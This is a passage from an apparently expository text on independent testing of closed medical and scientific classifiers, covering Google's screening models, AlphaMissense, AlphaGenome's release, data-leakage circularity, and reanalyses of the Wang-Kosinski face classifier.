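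They refused to release the trained model. They argued that regulators would probably treat it as a medical device and that people might misuse it if it circulated without approval. They also wanted the development of such products to remain commercially viable, and they cited evidence that attackers can sometimes extract information about the training data from a model's weights. They did not directly answer the proposal to publish predictions and labels, saying only generally that they were cautious about sharing anything derived from patient data.

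The reply is convincing about the American images, which Google did not own, but less convincing about the method. The original paper had promised enough detail for independent replication, and the need for an addendum shows that it had not provided it. The experiment with pixel values on the eye photographs also shows how much a single unrecorded setting can matter. The concern about misuse is a reason not to post the model on a public website, but a weaker reason to refuse a test by approved researchers who would never use its answers to treat anyone. The concern about leaking patient information would still apply to such a test.

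### Tests of the breast-screening model up to 2026

In March 2026 Google and its partners in the National Health Service (NHS) published two large studies of an updated system, version 1.2. Google employees co-wrote both, so neither is independent. The developers had also changed the design since 2020, so the results cannot confirm the original version's scores.

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, first ran an AI system on old mammograms from 115,973 women at five British screening services. They replaced any woman whose images had helped to train or test the system, which only someone with the training list could do. Counting every cancer found within 39 months, the system had a sensitivity of 54.1%, against 43.7% for the first human reader, and a specificity of 94.3%, against 95.2%. That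 works out at about 210 more cancers flagged and roughly 1,000 more false alarms, or about five for each extra cancer.

Next they connected the system to 12 screening sites in London, where it read 9,266 new cases between November 2023 and February 2024. Staff did not see its answers, so it did not affect anyone's care. The developers had chosen the cut-off using mammograms from about 2016, and it was far too sensitive for the new cases. The system flagged 11.3% of women at one of the two services and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the team raised the cut-off. The system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, while the human readers flagged 4.7% at both services. The team had wanted the system to stay within two percentage points of the human readers, but it missed that target at the second service.

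The AUC barely changed. Measured for each breast and counting only cancers found at screening, it was 0.98 on both the old and the new mammograms. The system still ranked suspicious images above normal ones well, but the old cut-off was no longer suitable. Newer X-ray machines were probably part of the reason. In the study of old mammograms, the system had flagged 10.9% of women imaged on a newer model from one manufacturer, against 6.3% on the older one. A hospital with only the published AUC would have had no warning of this, and one using the published cut-off would have recalled far too many women.

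Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, studied what happens when people act on an AI system's output. In British screening, a further review called arbitration settles disagreements between the two readers, and at some centres it covers every woman whom either reader has flagged. They used past cases from 45,602 women, replaced the second reader with the system, and had 22 professionals carry out the arbitration. The final sensitivity was 49.2% with the system and 48.0% with two human readers, and specificity was 96.8% against 96.5%. Using the system required 46% fewer ordinary readings but 53% more arbitrations.

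Much of the system's apparent advantage disappeared during arbitration. Some cancers cause symptoms between screening visits, after a mammogram that the original readers had passed as normal. Before arbitration, the system and the first reader together flagged 32.4% of these cancers, and two human readers flagged 15.4%. After arbitration, the figures were 8.8% and 5.9%. The reviewers overruled the system in 93 cases where it had correctly flagged a woman with cancer, although it had marked the wrong spot in 36 of the 84 cases where the cancer's location was known. Outsiders can't predict this from a table of the classifier's answers alone, because the outcome also depends on whether reviewers accept those answers.

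### Rebuilding classifiers from a description

Edward Raff's *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019) measured how often a published description is enough to rebuild a method. Between 2012 and 2017, Raff tried to program the methods of 255 machine-learning papers without looking at the original code. He counted a paper as reproduced if his program confirmed at least 75% of its claims, and he reproduced 162 (63.5%). Gundersen and colleagues had less success with papers that shared data but not code. The two results are not directly comparable, because Raff chose papers that interested him and Gundersen's team worked to a time limit.

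Raff recorded 26 features of every paper to see which were associated with successful rebuilding. He succeeded more often with papers that specified their settings and papers whose authors answered his emails. Code release and year of publication made no detectable difference. The strongest predictor was how easy the paper was to read, but Raff measured this by how many times he had to read a paper before he could write the program, so it partly reflects how hard the rebuilding was.

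AI agents can now do much of this programming, so missing code is less of an obstacle than it was for Raff or for Voets and colleagues. An agent could try many more than three ways of rescaling the pixels, but the obvious way to identify the settings Google used is to compare each result with the published score. If the agent tried 200 combinations and kept the one closest to 0.99 on Messidor-2, it would have tuned on the test set, and the match would be poor evidence that it had recovered the original method.

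Even perfectly recovered code would not settle the eye dispute. The agent would still have one grade per training image, where Google had up to seven, and its photographs would come from a single American source. It could not work out from the paper how 54 doctors had graded each of more than 100,000 photographs. If its detector scored 0.95, the labels, the cameras or an error in the original study could still explain the score.

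McKinney and colleagues measured the effect of changing the training data while keeping the system's design the same. They trained one version on British mammograms alone, and its AUC on the American test set was 0.757, compared with 0.811 for the version also trained on American mammograms. Researchers who rebuilt the system exactly from the British images should therefore expect the lower score on American women. They could not confirm this, because the American test set is also private.

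## AlphaMissense, published as predictions without the trained model

Haibe-Kains and colleagues had suggested that Google publish its breast-screening model's individual predictions if it could not share the images. In September 2023 Google DeepMind did something similar on a far larger scale with AlphaMissense, a classifier that predicts whether a missense mutation, which swaps one amino acid in a protein for another, is harmful. DeepMind did not release the trained model but published a score for every possible missense mutation in human proteins. Outsiders can therefore look up the model's prediction for almost any mutation it was built to assess, though they cannot run it themselves.

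### Missense variants

A gene is a stretch of DNA with the instructions for making a protein, which is a chain of amino acids. A missense variant is a change to a single DNA letter that puts a different amino acid into the chain. Some missense variants cause serious illnesses, such as sickle-cell anaemia and cystic fibrosis, but most have little or no effect. The average person carries more than 9,000 of them, so a doctor looking for the cause of a rare disease may have to find one harmful variant among thousands of harmless ones.

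According to DeepMind's announcement of AlphaMissense, *A catalogue of genetic mutations to help pinpoint the cause of diseases* (2023), about 71 million missense variants are possible in humans. Researchers have seen more than 4 million of them in people, and experts have classified about 2% of those, or roughly 0.1% of the total. ClinVar, a public archive of variants and their links to disease, collects such expert labels, with "pathogenic" meaning harmful and "benign" meaning harmless.

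### Training on frequencies, tuning on clinical labels

DeepMind trained AlphaMissense mainly on labels based on how common each variant is, rather than on expert labels. Natural selection tends to keep harmful variants rare, so a variant that many people carry is probably harmless. So is a variant common in other primates, whose proteins are very similar to ours. The team took AlphaFold, its program for predicting a protein's shape from its amino acids, and trained it further to distinguish variants commonly seen in humans and closely related primates from variants never seen. The first group counted as benign and the second as pathogenic.

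Many of the "pathogenic" labels must be wrong. About 67 million of the 71 million possible variants have never turned up in anyone, and the finished AlphaMissense rates about 40 million of all possible variants as likely benign. At least 36 million unseen variants must be among those 40 million. Training can still work as long as unseen variants are harmful more often than common ones.

DeepMind stressed that AlphaMissense beat other methods on ClinVar without "explicitly training on such data". But ClinVar labels still played a part in three later steps:

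1. DeepMind used them to choose between versions of the model and to set its training options. This comes from Parry, Bosc and colleagues, in *PrimateAI-3D outperforms AlphaMissense in real-world cohorts*, who cite DeepMind's paper in *Science*. They work for Illumina, a maker of gene-sequencing machines that has a rival predictor.
2. DeepMind fitted a logistic regression to ClinVar labels to turn the model's raw output into a score from 0 to 1, according to EMBL-EBI's *Understanding pathogenicity scores from AlphaMissense*, part of an online course from the European Bioinformatics Institute.
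3. It chose the cut-offs to give 90% precision, meaning that nine out of ten variants with a given label deserve it. Scores below 0.34 became "likely benign", scores above 0.564 "likely pathogenic", and those in between "uncertain".

Choosing the best of several versions on ClinVar can raise the ClinVar AUC slightly, much as picking *k* on the test set inflates a score. Rescaling the scores can't change the AUC, because it leaves the variants in the same order. But the rescaling and the cut-offs determine what the scores and labels mean, and that meaning depends on the mix of variants in ClinVar.

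A "likely pathogenic" label, like the ear clinic's "diseased" answer, would be right less often where harmful variants were rarer. If half of the ClinVar variants used to set the cut-offs were harmful, but only one in ten of a patient's variants were, the label's precision would drop from 90% to 50%, even though the classifier and its AUC were unchanged.

### What DeepMind released

The public part of AlphaMissense consists of:

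- a score for each of the 71 million possible missense variants, of which 57% count as likely benign, 32% as likely pathogenic and 11% as uncertain;
- scores for all 216 million ways of swapping one amino acid in more than 19,000 human proteins, most of which need more than one change to the DNA;
- the average score for each gene;
- the code for the model, for the quantities that training minimised, and for preparing the inputs.

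Google DeepMind released the code for *AlphaMissense* but not the weights. The team writes in the accompanying notes that the code is therefore only an "implementation reference" and can't make new predictions. DeepMind gives no reason for withholding the weights in either the notes or the announcement. The list of released items also includes no record of which variants DeepMind trained on.

The only substantial change since then has been to the licence. DeepMind at first allowed only non-commercial use of the scores, but since 13 March 2024 anyone, including companies, may use them if they credit the source. Several public databases now display the scores, as the European Bioinformatics Institute reported in *AlphaMissense data integrated into Ensembl, UniProt, DECIPHER and AlphaFold DB*. DeepMind has archived the code, and its notes still list the weights as not provided.

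For most classifiers, a file with one prediction per test item reveals nothing about new items. But AlphaMissense has a finite number of possible inputs, and DeepMind published scores for all of them. If a variant is found to cause disease tomorrow, an outsider can look up the score AlphaMissense gave it in 2023. DeepMind can't have trained on a label that didn't exist, so this comes close to testing a locked model on new items. However, the new label may not be independent of the score. Livesey, Badonyi and colleagues (2025) warn in *Guidelines for releasing a variant effect predictor* that existing predictors may influence ClinVar labels. If an expert consulted the AlphaMissense score before classifying the variant, agreement between the two is weaker evidence that the score is accurate.

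The table would also help anyone who retrained the model from the published code. Voets and colleagues had only two AUCs to check their rebuilt eye-disease detector against. Someone rebuilding AlphaMissense could compare 216 million scores one by one, and close agreement on nearly all of them would be strong evidence that they had the method right. This holds only if they did not train on the published scores, since a network trained on them could match them even if its method differed from DeepMind's.

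Outsiders cannot answer some questions without the model's weights. The table has no scores for two changes in the same protein, for added or missing amino acids, or for proteins of other species. Researchers who want predictions that are not in the table can write to DeepMind, according to Google DeepMind's *Predictions for AlphaMissense* (2023). Outsiders also cannot remove part of the model to see how much it contributes.

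### Two kinds of circularity

*Variant effect predictor correlation with functional assays is reflective of clinical classification* (Livesey and Marsh, 2025) describes two forms of data leakage in tests of mutation predictors. Variant-level circularity occurs when developers trained or tuned the predictor on some of the test variants, the same problem as the copied photographs in the ear clinic's test set. Gene-level circularity occurs when the test variants are new but come from genes in the training set, or from closely related genes. The predictor can then score well by learning which genes usually have harmful variants.

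In an invented example, genes A and B each have 100 classified variants, of which 90 are harmful in A and 10 are harmful in B. A rule that uses only the gene calls every variant in A harmful and every variant in B harmless, and it is right for 180 of the 200.

| | Harmful variants | Harmless variants | The rule's answer | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene A | 90 | 10 | Always "harmful" | 90 of 100 |
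| Gene B | 10 | 90 | Always "harmless" | 90 of 100 |
| Both | 100 | 100 | | 180 of 200 |

The rule is right 90% of the time without knowing anything about individual variants. Its AUC is just as impressive. The 100 harmful and 100 harmless variants form 10,000 pairs:

- In 8,100 pairs the harmful variant is in A and the harmless one in B, and the rule ranks them correctly.
- In 100 pairs it is the other way round, and the rule ranks them wrongly.
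- In 1,800 pairs both variants are in the same gene. The rule gives them equal scores, which count as half right.

The AUC is (8,100 + 900) / 10,000 = 0.90. Within each gene, every pair is a tie, so the AUC is 0.5. A doctor who has found an unfamiliar variant in gene A needs to know how it differs from other variants in A, which the rule cannot show.

The overall AUC is also a poor measure of real improvement. If a better predictor still scored everything in A above everything in B, but also ranked 80% of the same-gene pairs correctly, its AUC would be (8,100 + 1,440) / 10,000, or about 0.95. Improving from chance to 80% within genes raises the AUC by only about 0.05, because only 18% of the pairs are same-gene pairs.

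Testers can deal with gene-level circularity in three ways. They can exclude every gene that the developers trained on, along with its close relatives, which requires a list of the training variants. They can calculate the AUC separately for each gene, or they can use equal numbers of harmful and harmless variants from each gene. With ten harmful and ten harmless variants from each of genes A and B, the gene-only rule gets 20 of 40 right. The last two methods need no information from the developers, but they can leave much less data for testing. Livesey and Marsh describe a community test, the CAGI Annotate-All-Missense challenge, in which balancing the genes cut the number of variants from 10,456 to 2,140.

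A predictor can have variant-level circularity without training on expert labels. Medical guidelines accept a frequency above 5% in a reference population as sufficient reason to call a variant benign, so training on frequencies gives a predictor the evidence behind many of ClinVar's benign labels. AlphaMissense is exposed to this problem, and outsiders cannot remove the affected variants from a test without a list of its training variants. Livesey and Marsh reduce the problem by taking their harmless examples from the general population, where most variants are very rare, instead of from ClinVar.

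### Illumina's comparison

DeepMind's free score table made it easy for a competitor, Illumina, to test AlphaMissense. In January 2024 Parry and colleagues compared it with Illumina's predictor, PrimateAI-3D. Both predictors learned from variants that are common in primates, but AlphaMissense learned mainly from human variants, while most of PrimateAI-3D's training data come from other species. Their scores are highly correlated (0.83, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

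| Test | Material | Better predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels in ClinVar | Average AUC over genes | AlphaMissense, 0.951 against 0.940 |
| Laboratory measurements of damaged proteins | 31 genes | AlphaMissense in 16 genes, PrimateAI-3D in 15 |
| New mutations in children with developmental disorders, autism or heart defects | 27,505 patients and 2,997 healthy people | PrimateAI-3D in all three groups |
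| Traits of UK Biobank volunteers | 454,712 people, 76 pairs of a gene and a trait | PrimateAI-3D |
| Protein levels in the blood of UK Biobank volunteers | 41,836 people, 701 genes | PrimateAI-3D |

The tests on patients look at new mutations, which a child has but neither parent does. Only some of a patient's new mutations cause the disease, but a good predictor should still give patients' new mutations higher scores on average than those of healthy people. The Biobank tests check whether variants with higher scores have larger effects on a trait or occur with lower levels of a protein. None of these tests uses expert labels, so DeepMind's tuning on ClinVar could not have helped AlphaMissense on them.

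The tuning could have helped on ClinVar itself. Parry and colleagues did not remove the variants that DeepMind had used for tuning, and they suggest that this explains AlphaMissense's lead there. Their ClinVar test does avoid gene-level circularity, because they averaged AUCs calculated separately for each gene. The lead was only 0.011, so variant-level circularity could plausibly explain it, but the comparison can't show that it does. On the laboratory measurements, the result was a tie.

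Illumina's results also call for some caution. All eight researchers were Illumina employees, and six of the seven tests came from the company's earlier paper on PrimateAI-3D, where that model beat 16 other predictors on all six. The tests on patients also pool variants from all genes, so a predictor can score well by identifying genes that tolerate little change, even if it ranks variants within a gene poorly. Parry and colleagues promised to release the test data only on publication. Repeating the Biobank tests also requires applying for access to the volunteers' records.

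### A benchmark of 97 predictors

Livesey and Marsh, of the University of Edinburgh, had no stake in either product. They compared 97 predictors on 36 human proteins using deep mutational scans, experiments in which researchers make thousands of altered versions of one protein and measure how well each still works. The scans do not depend on expert labels. Livesey and Marsh also dropped every variant recorded in ClinVar or in gnomAD, a large database of variants found in the population, which left 207,460 variants.

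Livesey and Marsh measured how closely each predictor's ranking of the variants in a protein matched the ranking from the experiment. Ranking variants within one protein at a time rules out gene-level circularity. Some predictors skip parts of a protein that are hard to score, which can inflate their results, so Livesey and Marsh compared the predictors two at a time on the variants that both had scored. They then ranked each predictor by the share of these comparisons it won.

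CPT-1, a predictor that was not trained on human population data, came first with 92.8%. AlphaMissense was second with 90.7%, a gap that could be due to chance. Even the best predictors match the experiments only partly. The best predictor's correlation for each protein averaged 0.58 across proteins, and for two proteins it was only about 0.3.

The benchmark may still favour AlphaMissense slightly. According to Parry and colleagues, DeepMind decided when to stop training partly by checking the model against published scans of this kind. Livesey and Marsh raise the same concern about another predictor, ESM-1v, which its developers chose from several candidates using similar checks. Outsiders cannot measure the effect on AlphaMissense because they would need the versions that DeepMind rejected.

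Livesey and Marsh then ran a conventional clinical test on 819 proteins, deliberately leaving in any variants that developers had used for training. The rankings changed a great deal. SNPred and MetaRNN, both trained on clinical labels, rose from 13th and 18th on the experiments to first and second. Livesey and Marsh calculated the AUC for each protein separately, so gene-level circularity can't explain the jump. The most likely explanation is that these predictors had been trained on some of the test variants. They may also have learned something about disease that the experiments miss, but Livesey and Marsh think this unlikely. AlphaMissense gained little from the clinical test compared with the predictors trained on clinical labels.

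PrimateAI-3D is not among the 43 predictors that Livesey and Marsh added for this study. They left out any that required a paid subscription or a restrictive licence, but didn't name the ones they left out. Readers therefore can't tell from their benchmark whether AlphaMissense or PrimateAI-3D performs better.

### Which claims the score table settled

AlphaMissense is clearly one of the best predictors of its kind. In *AlphaMissense is better correlated with functional assays of missense impact*, Ljungdahl, Kohani and colleagues (2023) found that its predictions correlated better with laboratory measurements than those of 38 earlier predictors. Livesey and Marsh summarise two tests by other teams. Tabet and colleagues checked how well 24 predictors could infer the traits of volunteers in UK Biobank and a similar American collection. AlphaMissense was among the three best on the UK data.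 It also ranked in the top three in the gene-balanced part of the CAGI challenge, once Livesey and Marsh set aside predictors that use frequencies directly. These tests used different data and avoided most forms of circularity, so their agreement is good evidence.

DeepMind's claim to have the most accurate method has not held up as well. CPT-1 matches AlphaMissense on the laboratory measurements, and the only direct comparison with PrimateAI-3D comes from its maker. Joseph Marsh, one of the two Edinburgh researchers, told Scientific American in 2023 that AlphaMissense was probably the best available but had "a good chance" of losing that position within two or three years.

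The labels are the weakest part of the release because they can be unreliable for a particular gene even if they perform well on average. *Genetic variant classification by predicted protein structure* compared them with experiments on IRF6, a gene involved in cleft lip and palate. The researchers tested which human versions of the gene restored normal development in zebrafish that lacked their own. AlphaMissense labelled 34 of the 37 variants pathogenic, including 15 of the 18 that the experiments showed to be harmless, so for this gene it behaved almost like the gene-only rule.

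*Assessing the Utility of ColabFold and AlphaMissense in Determining Missense Variant Pathogenicity* reported a less extreme result for the genes behind an inherited muscle weakness. AlphaMissense classified 31 of the 42 harmful variants correctly but labelled 9 of the 19 harmless ones pathogenic. Both samples are small, and researchers may be more inclined to write up surprising failures, so these cases are weak evidence of the error rate across all genes.

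The gene CPA1 shows a likely cause of some of the errors. Variants that give its protein a harmful new behaviour can lead to inflammation of the pancreas, whereas variants that stop the protein working are usually harmless. *Making sense of missense* reports that AlphaMissense often labelled the second kind pathogenic. It had correctly identified damage to the protein, but this damage does not usually make people ill.

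### The 2025 release guidelines

The Atlas of Variant Effects Alliance, an international group that maps the effects of mutations, published its release guidelines in 2025. Livesey and colleagues drew them up with researchers who build predictors themselves, including Debora Marks of Harvard, whose laboratory produced several that rank near the top of the Edinburgh benchmark. They recommend that developers:

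- release the trained model with its weights, under an open-source licence;
- release the scripts that prepared the data, so that others can find leakage such as duplicated variants;
- publish all scores free of restrictions, in a permanent public archive;
- list every variant used in training, in the same format as the scores.

Livesey and colleagues want the weights published because training is partly random, so two runs of the same code can produce somewhat different models. They also warn against offering a predictor only through a website, since many such sites disappear within a few years. The Edinburgh benchmark had to drop three predictors from an earlier edition because nobody could run them any more.

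Livesey and colleagues ask for a list of the training variants, not just the name of a database, because databases like ClinVar change constantly. Where privacy rules prevent publishing the list, developers should state the exact database version and every filtering step so that others with access can rebuild it. Livesey and colleagues advise against using training data that developers can't disclose. If a predictor uses other predictors' scores as inputs, testers also need to know what those predictors were trained on.

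The guidelines appeared after AlphaMissense's release in 2023, so DeepMind could not have followed them. By their standards, AlphaMissense did well on sharing scores, especially after the licence change, and poorly on sharing weights and training variants. Livesey and colleagues also criticise its labels. "Likely pathogenic" already has a formal meaning in medicine, based on a review of several kinds of evidence, and a patient who sees it next to a computer score could easily mistake it for a diagnosis. They prefer terms such as "probably damaging", which the older predictor PolyPhen-2 uses.

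### The argument against open scores

Developers can use the free AlphaMissense scores as inputs to new predictors, which then inherit whatever AlphaMissense learned. For example, AlphaMissense may have given a variant a low score because the variant is common. Even if a developer keeps this variant out of the new predictor's training data, testing the predictor on it is still biased, because the AlphaMissense score carries information about how common the variant is, and ClinVar may list the variant as benign for that same reason.

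Livesey and colleagues trace the argument for withholding scores to the 2023 paper that introduced PrimateAI-3D. They accept that the problem behind this argument exists, but reply that restricting the scores does more harm, because outsiders need them to find out whether a predictor's results are inflated. People can therefore never trust a closed predictor on the basis of independent testing.

The reply is convincing about how to judge the original predictor. Illumina could test AlphaMissense without DeepMind's permission, while the Edinburgh benchmark had to leave out predictors with restrictive licences. But the reply does not solve the problem for new predictors built on open scores. Publishing training lists would do more to solve it, because a tester with the lists for every input could remove the affected variants. That requires all the developers to publish their lists, and DeepMind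 did not include one in its release of AlphaMissense.

### AlphaGenome and its atlas

DeepMind's next large genetics model, AlphaGenome, has a much more open release. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*, published in *Nature* in January 2026, describes the model. The journal had drawn criticism in 2024 for publishing DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 without its code. AlphaGenome covers the 98% of the genome that does not code for proteins. It takes a stretch of up to a million DNA letters and predicts thousands of laboratory measurements, such as how active a gene is in a certain type of cell. To estimate a mutation's effect, researchers run the model on the sequence with and without the change and compare the results.

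According to Google DeepMind's *Access AlphaGenome on Hugging Face*, AlphaGenome's weights are available immediately to anyone who accepts the terms of use. DeepMind has also released the code and all the training, validation and test data except the GTEx measurements, whose licence prevents their release. This meets most of the guidelines, but the terms allow only non-commercial use by non-commercial organisations, a restriction that an open-source licence would not permit. The terms also cover any model trained on AlphaGenome's predictions.

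In September 2026 DeepMind followed this with a table of predictions for all 9 billion possible single-letter changes in the human genome, which it described in *AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026). The atlas also gives each change a single score, the AlphaGenome Variant Impact (AVI) score, which combines the predictions of AlphaGenome and AlphaMissense. Scientific American reported that the atlas is free for non-commercial use, but that drugmakers and other businesses will need a licence.

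| The guidelines ask for | AlphaMissense (2023) | AlphaGenome (2026) | AVI score in the atlas (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Withheld | Released for non-commercial use | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| Free scores | Yes, for any use since March 2024 | Yes, for non-commercial use, through the atlas | Yes, for non-commercial use |
| Training data | No list of variants in the release | Released, except GTEx | Not mentioned in the announcement |

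Switzerland Omics (2026), a genomics group that reviewed DeepMind's paper on the atlas, describes the AVI score as the output of a small neural network that combines 18 inputs, ten from AlphaGenome and one from AlphaMissense. The others include how little a DNA position has changed during evolution. DeepMind trained the network on variants from version 4.1 of gnomAD. It labeled variants with a frequency below 0.1% in every ancestry group "impactful" and more common ones "neutral". An outsider could use this description to assemble a similar pool of variants, but could not identify the exact ones DeepMind used, because DeepMind then balanced the two groups by type of mutation.

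The AVI score improves on AlphaMissense's labels in one respect. It ranks a change among all possible changes instead of estimating the chance that the change causes disease, so it doesn't depend on the mix of variants in ClinVar. A score of 20 means that the change is in the top 1%.

The best evidence for the AVI score comes from ten laboratory screens that DeepMind kept out of training, in which researchers edited DNA and measured the effects. In eight of the ten, the AVI score agreed with the measurements better than any competing score. It also did well on ClinVar, but Switzerland Omics cautions that some circularity may remain even after DeepMind removed direct overlap between training and test variants. To rule this out, an outsider would need the gnomAD variants that DeepMind selected for the AVI score and the variants it used to train and tune AlphaMissense three years earlier.

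## A face classifier published without its photographs

In a 2018 paper in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University claimed that software could often tell from a photograph whether someone was gay or straight. They released their classifier's feature matrix but not the photographs. Outsiders can therefore retrain the last stage of the classifier, which they can't do with AlphaMissense because DeepMind released its predictions without the trained model. But they can't see how a photograph became a row of numbers.

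### From dating profile to prediction

Wang and Kosinski built the classifier in six steps:

1. They collected photographs from public profiles on a US dating website and labelled people gay or straight by the gender of the partners they were looking for.
2. They used Face++, a commercial face-analysis service, to find and crop each face and to mark the position of features such as the eyes and jaw.
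3. They paid online workers to check the photographs, for example to confirm that the person's gender matched the profile.
4. They removed users until the gay and straight groups had similar sizes and ages. This left 35,326 photographs of white Americans, about half of those they had collected.
5. They ran each face through VGG-Face, an existing network trained to recognise 2,622 celebrities, which turned it into a face vector of 4,096 numbers.
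6. They compressed the vectors and fitted a logistic regression to predict the label, testing it by cross-validation.

With one photograph per person, the classifier scored 81% for men and 71% for women, though the description on the archive page gives 74% for women. With five photographs, it scored 91% for men and 83% for women. Human judges scored 61% and 54%.

These percentages are AUCs, not the share of people that the classifier labels correctly. In their *Author Note*, an online reply to critics, Kosinski and Wang illustrate the difference with 1,000 men, 70 of whom are gay. With an AUC of 0.91, the 100 men with the highest scores include 47 gay men and 53 straight men. Elsewhere in the note, they treat the 91% as ordinary accuracy and concede that calling everyone straight would be right more often.

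### What the archive holds

The public archive contains a data file and an R script. Andrew Gelman reprints the script's header in *Gayface Data Replicability Problems* (2024). In it, Wang and Kosinski explain what they changed to protect the people in the photographs. They removed some variables, including the positions of the facial features. They added a little random noise to all continuous variables, including age and the face vectors, and they "reordered" the vectors. They warn that the results may therefore be "minimally different" from the published ones.

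| Step | Can an outsider rerun it from the archive? |
|---|---|
| Choosing and collecting photographs | No, the website's name is secret |
| Labelling people gay or straight | No, the labels are there but the profiles are not |
| Checking and cropping faces | No |
| Balancing the groups | Yes, with altered ages |
| Turning faces into vectors | No, VGG-Face is public but the photographs are not |
| Classifying by the shape of the face | No, the positions of the features are missing |
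| Fitting and testing the regression | Yes, on altered vectors |

The script also covers only the first two of the paper's studies, and its header bars any new research with the data.

Kosinski had a separate reason for hiding the website's name, which was to "discourage copycats", as he told *The Economist* according to Dan Simpson (2017), a statistician writing on Gelman's blog. Simpson objects that gay dating sites cater to narrow groups, and that users choose different pictures for different sites. Without the name, outsiders cannot judge whether the sample resembles gay men in general.

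Wang and Kosinski answer that the classifier did about as well on Facebook photographs. But Simpson points out that they counted a man as gay only if he said he was interested in men and had liked at least two pages popular with gay men, such as "Manhunt". That sample, much like one from a dating site, leaned towards men who display their orientation.

### Five million reshuffles

Gelman published a reanalysis by an anonymous psychologist and a collaborator, who tested the step that balances the groups. Because Wang and Kosinski removed some users at random, the number left should depend on the order of the rows. In March 2022 the reanalysts shuffled the archive's full dataset 5 million times and applied the balancing procedure after each shuffle. The procedure left 3,994 to 4,110 gay men, but the paper gives 3,947. It left 3,760 to 3,846 gay women, but the paper gives 3,441.

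They argued that someone must have put the data in a particular order to produce the published selection, and called this "the only viable conclusion". Gelman doubted that it was the only one, though he agreed that the dataset did not seem to have been assembled quite as described. He had not examined the data or run the code.

One innocent explanation is that the archive differs from the data used for the paper, because Wang and Kosinski had added a small amount of noise to the ages, which the balancing depends on. That might account for a shortfall of 47 men, about 1%, but it is harder to see how it could account for a shortfall of at least 319 women, about 9%. As with the consistency test on published scores, the mismatch proves that something differs from the description but doesn't show what.

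The archive had changed by February 2023. Shuffling no longer affected the number of people, but the numbers still didn't match the paper. The collaborators then shuffled this version once and refitted the regression. Every AUC was below 0.57, compared with the 0.81 and 0.71 in the paper's abstract.

This would be the most damaging finding if it held up, but a biased selection can't easily explain it. Suppose the half of the photographs that Wang and Kosinski kept gives an AUC of 0.81, and the half they dropped contains no signal at all. A reshuffled selection would take about half its photographs from each group:

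- In a quarter of the pairs, both photographs come from the original selection, and the AUC is 0.81.
- In a quarter, both come from the dropped half, and the AUC is 0.50.
- In the rest there is one of each, and the AUC is about 0.67 if the scores follow bell curves.

The average is about 0.66. A result below 0.57 would mean that either the dropped photographs contradicted the others or the reshuffling broke something. For example, if the face vectors and labels are in separate tables matched by row, shuffling only one table would pair people with other people's labels and push the AUC towards 0.5. An outsider could check for this error by reading the code.

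No reply from Wang or Kosinski appears with the post. They last updated the *Author Note* in March 2022, more than two years before the post was published.

### A replication on new photographs

John Leuner, a master's student at the University of Pretoria, did not use the archive. For *A Replication Study* (2018), he collected 20,910 photographs from three dating sites, which he didn't name either. His sample covered many countries, and most of the people in it were white or Asian. He rebuilt the VGG-Face classifier and one that used only the distances between points on the face. He added a deliberately crude classifier, for which he shrank each cropped photograph to a grid of 25 coloured squares. The grid shows roughly how bright and how pink each part of the picture is, but not the shape of an eye or a nose.

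| AUC with one photograph per person | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Kosinski, VGG-Face | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Leuner, VGG-Face | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Leuner, distances between facial points | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Leuner, 25 coloured squares | 0.63 | 0.72 |

A classifier given a single square of average colour did barely better than chance, but one given 25 squares did as well as one given measurements of the face. The signal was therefore present in photographs that showed almost nothing of the face's structure. Leuner suggests possible sources including make-up, lighting, retouching and the way different websites compress pictures.

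The last of these is a serious problem for his own study. All his photographs of straight people came from one general dating site. Before he filtered the pictures, about 90% of the gay men's came from a site for gay men only, and about 93% of the gay women's came from a site for gay women only. If each site processes pictures in its own way, a classifier could score well by recognising the site.

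There may be a second leak. Leuner's tables list 15,431 people, of whom 3,212 had two or more photographs in the set, about 42% of all the photographs. (He gives 10,372 people in the text, but that is the number of photographs of men.) Leuner divided the photographs at random for cross-validation and doesn't mention keeping each person's pictures together. VGG-Face is designed to produce similar vectors for two pictures of the same person, so the regression could have matched test photographs to people whose labels were in its training data. This may partly explain why his scores rose to 0.78 for men and 0.88 for women with three photographs each, although averaging several pictures would also help a classifier without this leak.

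An outsider could look for this second leak in Wang and Kosinski's archive. The reanalysis counted individuals there, so the data must show which vectors belong to the same person. The archive can't be used to check for the first leak, because any trace of a website's processing would be mixed into the vectors and the website's name is missing.

### Grooming, camera angle or the shape of the face

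Wang and Kosinski found that gay men's faces looked slightly more feminine on average, and gay women's slightly more masculine. They linked this to a theory that hormone levels before birth influence both sexual orientation and face shape. In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell offered a simpler explanation. They surveyed 8,000 Americans and found that straight women wore more eyeshadow than lesbians, that gay men and women wore glasses more often, and that young straight men were more likely to have beards.

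They then tried guessing which of two women was the lesbian from the answers alone. They were right 63% of the time when they picked the one without eyeshadow and tossed a coin if both or neither wore it. Adding six more yes/no questions, about things like hair length and lipstick, raised this to 70%, almost the same as the 71% that Wang and Kosinski got from photographs. This shows that ordinary habits carry enough information to produce such a score, though it doesn't prove that Wang and Kosinski's classifier relied on eyeshadow.

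Camera angle could explain the differences in face shape. A picture taken from below makes the chin look larger and the nose shorter, features that Wang and Kosinski called masculine. Agüera y Arcas and his colleagues suggest that straight men more often hold the camera low and straight women hold it high, but they did not measure the angles of the dating photographs.

Leuner tested some of these ideas:

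- **Head angle.** None of the three angles he measured had a correlation above 0.16 with orientation. He had already discarded photographs with the head tilted far up or down, though, and he looked at each angle separately.
- **Beards and glasses.** He made beards equally common among gay and straight men and retrained the classifier, then did the same with glasses. The AUC stayed at about 0.67. He had too few straight women with glasses to repeat this for women, where the difference was largest. In his sample 20% of gay women and 4% of straight women wore them, which is enough on its own for an AUC of 0.58.
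- **Changed appearance.** He ran his classifiers on paired portraits of three people who had altered their angle, glasses, make-up or facial hair, and the predicted label never changed. Six pictures are very little evidence, and a classifier that ignored its input would have passed as well.

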